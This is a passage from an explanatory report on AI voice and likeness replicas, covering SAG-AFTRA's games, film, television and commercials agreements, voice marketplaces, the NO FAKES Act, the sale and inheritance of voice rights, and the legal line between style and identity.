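- **Person:** Remove the title, the costume and the story. If people still recognise a real performer's voice or face, the copy uses the person, and the performer has a say.
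- **Character:** Give the part to a performer who looks and sounds different. If people still recognise the invented figure, the copy uses the character, and its owner has a say.
- **Persona:** Replace the real voice and face with ordinary ones. If the remaining details still point to one real individual, the copy uses her persona. Whether she can object depends heavily on local law.

A copy may use more than one of these and need more than one permission. The test for a person is stricter than the Japanese ministry's because it ignores the title. It doesn't cover a union's right to bargain over the work.

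The software company plans to have Pim, the cartoon lighthouse keeper, talk to an audience on stage in Ruta's voice. Pim would still be Pim with another voice, so the show uses the company's own character. If Ruta's listeners recognise her voice without seeing Pim, the show also uses Ruta's identity. The company then needs her permission for live speech, which a contract for a singing voicebank may not include.

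A buyer might use Pim's voicebank to produce something like the smuggler's rasp. If he posts a song that doesn't mention the game and listeners hear only a hoarse sailor, he probably owes the studio nothing. If he calls the singer by the smuggler's name, he is using the studio's character, and under the Shanghai court's reasoning the studio might object to the voice as well. Ruta's claim depends on whether people recognise her through the rasp, and on whether her contract with the software company already lets buyers make such a song.

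Suppose that Ruta always performs in a yellow raincoat and greets every audience with "Evening, sailors". An umbrella company advertises with a robot that wears the coat and says the greeting in a flat, generic voice. The advertisement doesn't use Pim, the smuggler, or Ruta's own voice or face, but her fans know whom the company means. Under *White* she could probably sue in California if she were well known there, though Kozinski would have objected that she can't stop other people from using a yellow raincoat.

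## Union agreements on consent and pay

If the umbrella company had hired Ruta instead of imitating her, she could have asked it to report every use of her voice and to delete its copy after the campaign. The company could then have hired somebody who asked for less. Under a collective agreement, it would have much less to gain by doing that, because the union negotiates minimum terms for everyone the employer hires for work the agreement covers. A performer can still bargain for more than the minimum.

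Some contract terms, such as the right to suspend a replica during a strike, are of little use to a performer unless many others have them too. Employers settle strikes because they run out of performers, and they wouldn't run out if replicas of the strikers kept working. A studio that would barely notice one singer suspending her replica would notice two hundred doing so on the same day. SAG-AFTRA has put strike rules for replicas into its agreements on commercials, games, and films and television.

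### What counts as a replica

The film and television agreement calls a replica "employment-based" if a producer makes it in connection with a performer's job on the production, typically by scanning her. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes an "independently created" replica as one that the producer did not make, such as one the performer already had.

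The games agreement, officially the Interactive Media Agreement, uses similar categories but distinguishes them by source material, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's guide *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025). A digital replica is made primarily from performances that the agreement covers. An independently created digital replica is made from other performances, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into a generative AI tool. The second category applies to someone who has worked under a SAG-AFTRA agreement in the past three years but is not currently working under the games agreement.

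The category affects how much Ruta is paid. If her game studio trains a model on the lines she recorded as the smuggler, it owes her at least the union minimum for using the model. If the studio instead trains the model on her albums after her job ends, she may have to negotiate the fee without a minimum.

Both categories in games require the result to be "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. The union had proposed a broader test, under which a studio's own business records, such as a contract, would be enough to connect a replica with a performer. In a March 2025 chart of both sides' bargaining positions, SAG-AFTRA (2025) pointed out that actors in games mostly play characters who are not identifiable as them. The final agreement uses the employers' wording, but it does include a performer who is identifiable in the role of a character. The smuggler's rasp could therefore count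 as Ruta's, although Davis+Gilbert note that the agreement doesn't define "objectively identifiable".

The definition in the Audio Commercials Contract, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with advertisers' representatives, has no such requirement. A digital replica is a computer program, made wholly or partly from a performer's voice or performance, that can "independently generate new voice performances not previously rendered" by her. On its face, this would cover a voice blended from Ruta and nine other people, even if nobody recognised any of them. The definition SAG-AFTRA has published for its recording artists' agreement is much narrower. A replica must come only from recordings featuring one artist, or from replicas of that artist, and must be readily identifiable as that artist.

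A synthetic performer is not meant to be recognisable as any real person. Under the audio contract, it is a digital asset that meets three conditions:

1. The producer intends it to give the clear impression of a human performer, and it does, but the producer knows or should know that it is not recognisable as an identifiable one.
2. No human performer voices it.
3. It is not a digital replica.

The film and television agreement has a similar definition but now calls these assets "synthetics", so that the word "performer" refers only to people.

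### Consent and strikes in games

The games agreement followed a strike of nearly a year. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor and negotiator, told Reuters that AI was "the centerpiece of our proposal package", TRT World reported. Members ratified the agreement in July 2025, and it runs until 31 October 2028.

Before a studio makes or uses a replica, it generally needs the performer's written consent, either in a separate document or in a part of her contract that she signs separately. The studio must give her a reasonably specific description of the intended use. This description includes the game's genre, whether she would be returning to an earlier role, and whether there will be sexual content, violence or slurs, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

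The studio must also say whether it will use the replica for "real-time generation", where the game produces new speech while somebody is playing. Ruta could read a script before agreeing to ordinary replica dialogue, but nobody can show her the smuggler's lines in advance if players can hold a conversation with him.

A studio that wants to use the replica in a different game needs fresh consent, and usually can't ask for it when it first hires the performer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, another law firm's account, explains that this protects performers from pressure to sign away broad rights before they start the job. For a planned series, however, the studio can get consent at the outset if it describes the anticipated use. The studio also needs fresh consent when a use no longer matches the original description.

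Studios don't need consent for ordinary sound editing, or for early, unreleased versions of games in a franchise for which they have already hired the performer. For independently created replicas, they also don't need consent if the First Amendment protects the use, as with parody, or if an authorised third party supplies the replica.

During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to new material, but a studio can keep using a replica it has already built into a game for real-time generation. The employers had asked for this exception in March. The union had objected that a replica could go on producing dialogue even in a game whose actors were on strike, but it appears to have given way. The union had also wanted consent for the unreleased versions, but the employers largely got their exemption.

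The union did better on pay. For ordinary replica dialogue, a studio pays a session fee for every 300 lines, where a line averages ten words or is a single sound, such as a monster's roar. For real-time generation, the minimum is 7.5 times scale, the union's basic rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. In March the employers had proposed five times scale, and the union had asked for that amount for every year of use. If the 7.5 is a single payment, it is more than the employers first offered but less than the ten times scale that the union's formula would have produced over two years.

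Within 90 days of a game's release, the studio must send a usage report that lists the characters for which it used a replica and explains how it calculated the pay. An actor with one small role couldn't easily check such a report. The union receives information about many games and plans to use it to find employers who break the rules.

### Film and television in 2026

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the film and television producers, which ended another long strike, already required consent for most uses of a replica. The 2026 agreement keeps that structure and runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Several changes close gaps that producers could have used:

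| | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Protection was less explicit | Counts as employment-based, with full protection |
| Altering a performance | No further consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but only a script the performer had received by her last day on the scene counts |
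| Dubbing her into another language with a replica | No consent | Consent, for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Pay for an independently created replica | Freely negotiated | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human performance would earn them |

Residuals are payments for later showings or sales of a finished work. The second row matters because, under the old wording, a producer could have written a new scene after Ruta went home and argued that her replica was only performing the script.

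The consent procedure normally starts before the scan. Under the Network Code, a sister agreement for other kinds of television, a producer must give a performer at least 48 hours' notice before she helps make an employment-based replica (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). The film and television agreement works much the same way, with a specific description of the use and a separately signed consent. Since 2026, a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan. The producer doesn't have to volunteer the reason, so a performer who wants to know it should probably ask.

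Under another new rule, a producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer herself could refuse to work. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to honour those protections.

The agents' summary describes new notices to the union but doesn't mention a usage report like the one in games. A producer paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a publicly available AI system must tell the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. This doesn't give the union a veto. The Audio Commercials Contract is stricter, since producers need the union's consent to train generative AI on covered work or to let anyone else do so.

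The wording on synthetics is weaker than some of the publicity suggested, because it states an intention, which can change. *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (Hazelton, 2026) reports that producers "do not intend" to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". However, producers must be able to show that value compared with what a digital replica could do, and they must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed a human performer's pay.

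### What a replica earns in a commercial

A performer can earn money from a replica in several ways. A session equivalent pays her as if she had come to the studio. A use fee depends on where and for how long the finished work runs. A revenue share gives her a percentage of a product or service's revenue, and a flat fee is a single payment regardless of later use. Lovo paid Lehrman and Sage flat fees. The Commercials Contract combines session pay with use fees, so an advertiser pays more for a successful campaign than for one it soon abandons.

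The contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the Joint Policy Committee, the advertisers' bargaining body, gives a hypothetical example of an actor who appears in a commercial for a light yogurt. She agrees that future commercials may show her replica floating to represent the product's lightness. The advertiser may also show the replica flying or riding a magic carpet, because these convey the same idea. It must ask her again before using the replica to record a voiceover for a demo or giving the replica a different accent.

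The California statute and the NO FAKES Act leave open what counts as a reasonably specific description. Under the contract, a description qualifies if it gives the performer about as much information as she would get at casting and audition, for example from a script or storyboard. Future commercials must also be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start while the advertiser may still use the original commercial, a period of at most 24 months.

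Suppose Ruta narrates an online video for the umbrella company without appearing in it. She consents to a replica, and the company later uses it to narrate a second video, which runs for 13 weeks on its website and social media. The second-year rates apply to new commercials produced between 1 April 2026 and 31 March 2027 (Marcus, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract & Audio Commercials Contract Rate Sheets*, 2026). The off-camera session fee for that year is $643, calculated from other fees on SAG-AFTRA's current rate sheet that are fixed multiples or fractions of it. The 13-week use fee comes from XR Extreme Reach's *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Session and Use Summary* (2026).

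| Ruta's minimum pay for the second video | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Replica session pay: 1.5 × $643.00 | $964.50 |
| Digital use for 13 weeks, without paid YouTube advertising | $909.10 |
| Total without a credit | $1,873.60 |
| One session fee credited towards use | −$643.00 |
| Total with the credit | $1,230.60 |

There are two totals because the contract lets the company apply one session fee to use fees. Under the audio-only contract, session pay can't reduce digital use fees. On top of Ruta's pay, the company normally contributes 23.5% of that pay to the union's benefit plans, or $289.19 on the lower total.

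Holding fees keep a commercial available for further use. They normally equal one session fee per 13-week cycle, so keeping the video available for a second cycle could add another $643 before any credit towards use fees.

If Ruta had narrated the second video in person, her session pay would have been $643 and the use fee the same. The replica therefore costs the company $321.50 more in performer's pay. The company may still save on studio time and travel, but it can't use the replica to avoid paying her. An exception applies to performers whose negotiated pay already covers the session that the replica replaced.

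When the permitted period ends, the company must delete the replica and confirm this in writing within 90 days, unless Ruta has agreed in writing to let the company keep it. The company can keep finished commercials. The deletion rule gives Ruta some of the power to withdraw that individual contracts often lack, although she has to wait until the period ends.

The commercials agreements also discourage advertisers from replacing human performers with synthetic ones that don't represent a real person. An advertiser may not use a synthetic performer mainly to save money. Ordinarily, the commercial must also include at least one human principal performer, and the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees, plus any use fees a human would have earned, into the union's benefit plans. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues explain that this money benefits the members collectively. If the advertiser created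 the synthetic performer by putting Ruta's name or a recording of her into a prompt, it also needs her consent and owes her at least a session fee, even if the result sounds nothing like her.

### Replica Studios, Narrativ and voice marketplaces

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements with companies that supply replicas. In January 2024 it announced one with Replica Studios, a voice-AI company, that let actors create replicas of their voices and license them for games. In August 2024 it made another with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertisements.

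A performer who joins Narrativ sets her own price, at or above the minimum in the Audio Commercials Contract. An advertiser that wants her voice must name the product and send her the draft script. She can accept, refuse or ask for more, and the company may not use the replica in the advertisement until she agrees. This process is much closer to ordinary casting than a voicebank licence is.

SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) required Narrativ to suspend new uses of a performer's replica during a strike and to delete the replica and its source recordings when the performer ended the licence. Narrativ also may not use the recordings to train a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The addendum expired on 31 March 2025, and the parties had agreed to discuss a renewal after that.

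Other marketplaces pay by volume. ElevenLabs, a speech-AI company, lets people share clones of their own voices in a library and pays them according to how much text customers turn into speech. The performer doesn't need to approve each script, and her earnings depend on demand and the company's rate. At a hypothetical rate of three cents per thousand characters, three hundred ten-word lines of game dialogue would earn her about 50 cents, compared with a full session fee under the union's games agreement. She could still earn a good deal, but only if customers used her voice for an enormous amount of text.

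Little is known about what voicebank singers earn. Even where a voice's owner gets a share of revenue, as on VoiSona, the singer's contract determines whether any of it reaches her. Ruta could get a royalty on every copy of Pim's voicebank or a flat fee for her week in the studio. A buyer couldn't tell which from the price or the licence.

### Equity and the Japan Actors Union

British actors have threatened to refuse digital scanning. In December 2025, members of Equity, the UK performers' union, voted overwhelmingly to do so in an indicative ballot, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). An indicative ballot tests members' support, but Equity would need a formal one before calling industrial action. The union wants a standard it can enforce that requires producers to be open about their terms and to pay fairly for using a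 performer's voice and likeness.

Refusing to be scanned gives actors a good deal of leverage as long as producers need a scan to make a replica. It gives them less if a producer can make a replica from a film's own footage, which the 2026 American agreement acknowledges is possible, or clone a voice from a short recording. In that case, Equity needs a rule that covers replicas regardless of how producers make them.

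The Japan Actors Union relies more on public campaigns, guidance and requests to platforms. It is legally a cooperative, and many of its members are self-employed. In November 2024 it joined other industry bodies in asking producers not to use AI-generated voices in anime and dubbing, and to get actors' permission before using their voices in AI. The cloning site Fish Audio removed clones at the union's request. This helped the actors but brought them no payment, and the union had no contract with the people who had made the clones. The union's work with the ministry may eventually give its members more bargaining power, because a company has more reason to negotiate for a voice if copying it without permission could lead to a lawsuit.

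### Objections from performers and the union's replies

Some performers think that SAG-AFTRA should not have made the AI deals. PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* reports that, after the Replica Studios announcement, many experienced voice actors disputed the union's claim that "affected members" of the voiceover community had approved the deal. Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh replied in a letter to members, *Replica SAG-AFTRA Agreement*, that people with experience of voicing games had been deeply involved and that the negotiating committee had approved the deal unanimously. They also said that the deal's protections equalled or exceeded the AI terms for film and television.

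The letter shows that performers who knew the work took part, but a committee's unanimous approval isn't a vote by the voice actors whose market the deal would affect. Even a vote doesn't guarantee wide participation. In 2026, 91.4% of voters supported the film and television agreement, but turnout was only 19.3%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it (Screen Daily, 2026).

The critics' underlying worry seems to be competition. A performer who refuses to license her voice must still compete with replicas of performers who accept, and one replica can narrate hundreds of advertisements in a day. When the union announced the Narrativ deal, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that not all members would be interested, but that those who are "now have a safe option" (SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*).

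That is a good reply to someone who wants to forbid other members from licensing their own voices, but it is less helpful to an actor who loses work because they do. Minimum pay partly protects her, since an advertiser can't hire a colleague's replica for less than union scale. But the agreements don't limit how many jobs one replica can take. The union's complaint over Darth Vader in *Fortnite* was partly about this kind of loss.

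SAG-AFTRA's minimums would have helped Lehrman and Sage only if Lovo had agreed to follow them. Non-union actors may benefit indirectly if a union contract becomes the industry's usual standard, but clients can also hire them to avoid that standard.

The agreements bind only the companies that sign them. The union partly addresses this by barring its members from allowing their replicas to be used in a field its contracts cover unless the production is under the appropriate agreement. This rule is effective when a company wants a particular famous member's voice, but less so when any pleasant voice would do.

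Under the Narrativ deal, if an advertiser had not signed the union's contract, Narrativ would sign for that production and become the employer. The union then had a company to pursue over unpaid fees, and the advertiser didn't have to join the whole agreement. This works only if customers go through a marketplace that wants a relationship with the union, and someone who clones a voice at home with free software has no reason to use one.

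Companies can also go bankrupt, as Lovo did. *SAG-AFTRA's Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive*, guidance on the union's agreement for independent games, says that a buyer of a bankrupt company's assets takes on the obligations attached to them and must get the performer's consent for any future use of her replica. The union says it would pursue a buyer that ignored this and that right of publicity laws would help. Those laws matter especially if the buyer denies that the old contract binds it.

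### Why the NO FAKES Act exempts union licences

The NO FAKES Act would give performers a right against people who have never signed a union agreement. But its conditions for a valid licence would not apply to licences under a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas, so unions could negotiate their own terms.

The exemption probably exists because these conditions are meant to protect people who negotiate alone. A union has already negotiated for its members, and a single set of statutory rules might interfere with terms that suit a particular industry. Under the Commercials Contract, for example, the union may consent to a replica of a dead performer if nobody can identify or find her representative. Without the exemption, lawmakers would have to decide how this arrangement fits rules written for individual licences. The exemption also gives employers a reason to sign a union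 agreement, because they can then follow one set of rules for replicas.

The exemption is weak because an agreement can "address" replicas without protecting performers very well. From 2023 the film and television agreement had detailed rules on replicas, but producers could still use one to dub a performer into another language without asking her. That agreement would presumably have qualified for the exemption. The union has since negotiated a better rule, but it applies only to films that begin shooting in July 2027 or later.

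Congress could make the bill's conditions a minimum for collective agreements and let unions improve on them. That would protect a performer from a bad bargain, but it would also stop her union from trading one of those protections for something its members value more, such as higher pay, which the present exemption allows. A member can vote against such an agreement, but if the majority accepts it, she too may lose the bill's time limit on licences.

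## Whether a voice can be sold, inherited or licensed for ever

The NO FAKES Act limits the length of a licence because it lets a living person license her voice but not sell it. Assigning a right transfers it permanently to a new owner, who decides how to use it. A licence gives someone permission to use the right while the owner keeps it. In practice the difference can be small. If Ruta gives an agency a permanent, exclusive licence for every use of her voice, she still owns the right but can't do anything with it.

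### Two views of what a voice is

American lawyers trace the idea that a person's identity can be property largely to a 1953 case about baseball cards. Haelan, a chewing-gum company, had paid players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, so Haelan had no right it could enforce against anyone else. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a player also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant that right exclusively to a company.

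The argument for letting people sell such a right outright has three premises, each open to an objection:

1. A well-known voice is worth money, largely because of the performer's work. This is true of Ruta's, but a high price doesn't show that something should be for sale. Votes and kidneys would fetch good prices too.
2. A performer can get the full price only if the buyer can shut out everyone else. However, an exclusive licence can do much the same, provided that the law lets the licensee act against strangers.
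3. An adult should be free to sell what is hers. But few 20-year-olds can judge what their voices will be worth, or what software will do with them in 30 years. An agency can't judge this either, but it can spread the risk over a hundred voices, while Ruta has only one.

On the other view, a voice is part of the person. If an agency makes Ruta's voice praise a party she detests, listeners will connect the praise with her, and she can't replace her voice as a company replaces a logo. A defender of sales can reply that the same is true of names, yet fashion designers have sold businesses together with the right to trade under their own names.

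The next step in the argument is that nobody should be able to give up control of something so personal permanently, just as nobody can sell herself into slavery. The comparison is strained, because Ruta could still talk and sing after selling the right to make copies. The last step is the assumption that a ban on sales will keep her in control, but she could still grant a licence so broad that it amounts to a sale. The ban would also stop a dying singer from selling her voice to a company she trusts to support her children.

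The case for banning the sale of voices depends a good deal on which licences the law allows. Performers lose fairly little from a ban if they can still grant exclusive licences, but the ban also achieves little if those licences can be unlimited.

### The Japanese panel's disagreement

The Justice Ministry's panel in Japan was similarly divided, according to the ministry's summary. Some members thought the right of publicity derives from a person's rights in her own personality, so it belongs to her alone and she can't transfer it. Others thought it protects financial interests and would allow transfers within limits. An exclusive licence is valid on either view.

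The panel applied both views to a performer, X, who has a contract with a talent agency, Z. A stranger posts an AI copy of X's face or voice and earns money from it. In one version, X has given Z an exclusive licence, so Z may be able to claim damages, at least if it really had the market to itself and the stranger ignored a warning. Getting the copy deleted is harder, because Z would have to exercise X's right on her behalf. The panel thought Z had a fair chance of doing this if X owes Z a duty to act against infringers, but considered such duties exceptional.

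In the other version, X has transferred the commercial right to Z. Members who accept transfers would let Z enforce it as the owner, while those who reject them would treat the contract as an exclusive licence and give Z only a licensee's claims. Either way, X would presumably keep the separate right that protects her dignity and peace of mind, because that right is strictly personal. She could then object to an obscene recording even if Z owned the commercial right.

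### What the NO FAKES Act lets people sign away

The U.S. Senate's bill combines the two views. It calls the right over digital replicas "a property right", but a living person can't assign it. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026), added that the person can't lose it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order either. Creditors have tried to take a similar right before. In 2006 Ronald Goldman's family asked a California judge to give them O. J. Simpson's right of publicity because he owed them millions of dollars over Goldman's death, but the judge refused.

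The law firm Reed Smith says the ban on assignment is believed to protect artists from studios and labels that would use their bargaining power to demand permanent transfers. The limits on licences serve the same purpose. An adult's licence is valid for at most ten years, and a minor's for at most five, ending when the minor turns 18. An adult's 25-year contract would presumably stay in force for the first ten years, since the bill makes a licence valid "only to the extent" that it respects the limit. Neither limit applies to licences under the union agreements that the bill exempts.

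The bill also imposes liability for conduct under a licence only if the parties signed the licence after the bill became law, so it would not help the voice-assistant actor who agreed to uses of his voice "in perpetuity".

A voice licensed for ten years can also be used for longer, because recordings and films made under the licence may stay in use after it ends. This seems fair to a studio that has finished a film, but synthetic speech is so cheap to make that a company could stockpile recordings before its licence ends. Even if its software worked no faster than a human narrator, one computer running nonstop for the last 30 days would produce 720 hours of speech, enough for 72 ten-hour audiobooks. The company could then argue that it is allowed to sell them for decades.

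How much the cap still limits depends on the product. The protection for finished work covers recordings, images, films and transmissions, but doesn't clearly cover a voice model. So once Ruta's licence ended, the software company would probably need a new one to keep selling Pim's voicebank. A game whose characters hold live conversations would also need new permission, because it keeps generating speech. For audiobooks and advertisements, the cap is much weaker unless the contract forbids stockpiling. Congress could close most of this gap by protecting only works that the company had released before the licence ended.

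### Rothman's criticism

The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman thinks a transferable right can leave someone else in charge of a person's identity. She welcomes the NO FAKES Act's ban on assignment but considers the licences it allows too broad. Rothman (2024), in *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, imagines that the singer Charlie Puth signed a bad deal with his first manager, who licenses Puth's replica for advertising. The replica then endorses a political candidate whom Puth finds hateful. The public might believe the endorsement, and the bill might protect the people who made it.

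The committee has removed part of this danger, because a manager can no longer sign for a living adult. But if Puth himself signed a licence for "advertising" and a court accepted that as specific enough, the result could be the same. The bill's definition of a "right holder" also includes anyone who has acquired, through a licence, the right to authorise uses. An agency with such a licence could therefore approve replicas that Puth never saw during those ten years.

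Rothman also asks whether a performer could still take film roles while somebody else held an exclusive licence. An ordinary performance should not breach the licence, since it isn't a digital replica. The answer is less clear if the filmmakers alter her performance with visual effects.

Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, recommends that only the person herself be able to approve a licence, and suggests that the law require her to have a lawyer. Requiring a lawyer would protect people who click through an app's terms without reading them, but it would make small jobs impractical.

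The industry's reply is that performers need something they can license. *The Next Music Asset* (Fohrman and Mestel, 2026), a law-firm commentary, discusses the bill in terms of music licensing and investment. A company that pays to build and promote a voicebank wants assurance that the singer won't license the same voice to a competitor. The bill offers some of this assurance without a sale, because a label with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services could sue over an unauthorised replica of her even though it doesn't own her right.

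Rothman accepts licensing, so the remaining question is how much performers would lose if they could sell their voices for at most ten years at a time. Suppose a voice earns the same amount every year and a buyer discounts future income at 8% a year. Ten years of income are then worth about 54% of a permanent income. At 15%, which may be more realistic for an unknown singer, the figure is about 75%. On these assumptions, the cap would cost her between a quarter and a half of the upfront price, but she could license her voice again when she was better known. That seems a reasonable trade for most young performers, though perhaps not for a 70-year-old who wants to leave money to her family.

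### After the performer's death

An ownership right can pass to heirs like a house. If the right exists to protect a person's control over her own identity, it is harder to say whom it protects once she is dead. Lawmakers have chosen very different periods:

| | Status in early December 2026 | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Bill | 10 years, renewable in five-year steps up to 70 |
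| California | In force | 70 years |
| New York | In force | 40 years |
| Denmark | Bill | 50 years in an earlier draft |
| Japan | No statute | Unsettled |

California already protected dead celebrities, mainly against the use of their identities on goods and in advertising. AB 1836, in force since 1 January 2025, extended this protection to digital replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without the right holder's consent owes at least $10,000, unless an exception applies. The right holder does not have to be a relative, because Californians can transfer these rights by contract while they are alive or leave them by will.

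New York's rule, in force since May 2021, covers performers who lived in the state when they died. At first it applied only to replicas that the public was likely to think were authorised, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025 the state amended the law to require prior consent from heirs or executors, so a disclaimer no longer seems to be enough.

Under the NO FAKES Act, heirs could renew the right after ten years only if they showed authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Rothman objects that this rewards families who commercialise the dead and gives less protection to those who would rather not. Estate tax could also push families to license. If the tax authorities put a high value on a dead singer's replica right, her children might have to license it to pay the tax. Rothman and Anita Allen have argued that such rights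 should follow the wishes of the dead person and her relatives, and should not go to strangers.

The committee's version partly answers the objection. Continued sale of a recording in which the singer's voice is identifiable now counts as public use, so Ruta's heirs could renew the right just because her albums were still on sale. The family of someone who never released a recording would still have to find a public use for her voice or lose the right after ten years.

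Marilyn Monroe's estate shows how the business of licensing a dead person's image can pass from heirs to a company. She left most of her property to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg, and his widow later controlled the business that licensed Monroe's image. A brand-management company had bought the business by the time a federal appeals court held, in 2012, that it had no right of publicity to license. Monroe had legally been a New Yorker when she died in 1962, and the state recognised no such right after death. The NO FAKES Act would also cover people who died long ago, if the right holder registered in time and showed recent use, so whoever now holds Monroe's rights might control replicas of her until 2032.

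In Japan, the panel could not agree on whether heirs inherit the right of publicity. If they don't, the right ends when the performer dies. Her relatives may still have a claim of their own, because Japanese law protects their affection and respect for the dead. A court would mainly consider whether the use would have wronged her if she were alive, but also how long ago she died and how close the relatives were to her. An obscene fake would probably give them a claim. A family objecting to an ordinary action scene with a dead actor's face would have a better chance if the right of publicity could be inherited.

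Denmark would put its protection in the Copyright Act, although a person's voice is not a work they created. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), describes two rights in the earlier draft. Everyone could object to the publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and performers could also object to imitations of their performances. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), protection under that draft would last for 50 years after death.

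The draft was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026 but did not. The government introduced a bill on 8 October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). No final vote had been reported by early December, so the terms could still change.

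### A 20-year-old sells her voice

Suppose Ruta, at 20, takes $5,000 from an agency and signs a page that reads, "I transfer all rights in my voice to the agency, for ever." She has no lawyer and has not yet recorded anything.

Under current California law, the agency may well get what it paid for. In a 2014 case about two models, a state appeals court held that people can assign their publicity claims to a company. AB 2602 might stop the agency from relying on such a vague page to replace Ruta with a replica, but a sale of rights alone may not be the kind of service contract the law covers. If the sale is valid, it might include the rights that begin at her death, leaving none for her heirs.

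In Japan, the agency becomes either the owner or an exclusive licensee, depending on which half of the panel a judge agrees with. Neither view sets a limit in years, but a judge might refuse to enforce a permanent deal. In December 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that the singer Rina Aiuchi's former agency could not keep an indefinite veto over her stage name after their contract ended, because that part of the contract violated public policy.

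Under the NO FAKES Act, Ruta would keep the federal right. A court might try to uphold the deal by reading it as a licence, but the licence would expire by the time she was 30, and would probably be invalid from the start because "all rights" doesn't describe a use. A better-advised agency would ask for a ten-year exclusive licence to make and sell a singing voicebank. That licence would probably be valid, and would prevent Ruta from licensing a competing voicebank until she was 30. If she had signed at 17, with a court's approval, it would end on her eighteenth birthday. The ban on seizure protects Ruta if she goes bankrupt, but doesn't cover what happens to the licence if the agency goes bankrupt.

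The federal bill would also preserve claims over digital replicas under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. If Ruta lived in California, she might own the federal right to her voice while the agency owned the state one. She could then release a song made with a model of her own voice without breaking federal law, but the agency could try to sue her in a California court.

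## Imitation and style

A style is a way of singing, speaking, writing or drawing that many people could adopt, while an identity belongs to one person. Suppose Ruta slides up to her high notes, whispers the last word of each line and sets sea shanties to dance beats. Anyone can learn to sing this way, and even an agency that owned every right in her voice could not stop them.

One way to separate style from identity is to imagine another singer copying a single feature. The feature is style if listeners hear him trying something new, but part of Ruta's identity if they think they are hearing her or immediately think of her. Her whisper alone is plainly style, though the whisper, slides and shanties together might make her fans think of her, and so belong to her persona as her raincoat and greeting do. The boundary therefore depends on how many features somebody copies and how many other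 people share them. Timbre is closest to identity, because few people can change theirs enough to match someone else's.

### Why the law leaves style free

American copyright protects the way a work expresses something, but not ideas or methods, and courts usually treat style as an idea. In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the U.S. Copyright Office considered whether a new federal law should change this. Many artists and writers had asked for that change. One anonymous artist wrote that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style.

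The office took the harm seriously but did not recommend protecting style "at this time". It argued that an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from her particular works, and it wanted later artists to remain free to build on earlier styles. It also thought existing laws might already deal with the worst cases. Copyright applies if an imitation reproduces protected parts of a specific work, and unfair-competition law may apply if somebody passes the imitation off as the artist's own. The office said it might reconsider if these laws proved inadequate.

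In May 2025 the US Copyright Office returned to style in a report on AI training. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler quotes the office as saying that when training on a creator's work makes it possible to imitate her style, the imitation may affect her market even if the output isn't substantially similar to any one work. The firm notes that neither the Copyright Act nor controlling case law contains this idea. The argument concerns whether developers may train on her work without permission, and it would not give her a right in the style itself. The office released the report as a "pre-publication" version and had not issued a final one by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law (2025).

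The Copyright Act expressly permits imitation of sound recordings. In their case against Lovo, the actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage tried to get around this by listing what its clones had copied, including timbre, cadence, inflection and breathiness. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) reports that the judge called this "imperfect mimicry" and compared it to musical covers and impersonations. The actors' list mixed identity with style. Copyright protected neither, but New York's civil rights law gave the actors a claim over their voices.

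Some states have adopted copyright's tolerance of imitation in their own laws. By 2024, parts of New York's and Louisiana's publicity laws exempted new recordings that merely imitate a performer's voice. The Copyright Office thinks such exemptions are unnecessary. They could also weaken the laws considerably, because an AI song normally consists of new sounds. A federal court in Michigan went further in 2008, in a case the rock band The Romantics brought over a video game that used their "distinctive sound". The court held that federal copyright law overrode the band's publicity claim, though the sound was that of one song, not of the band's music in general.

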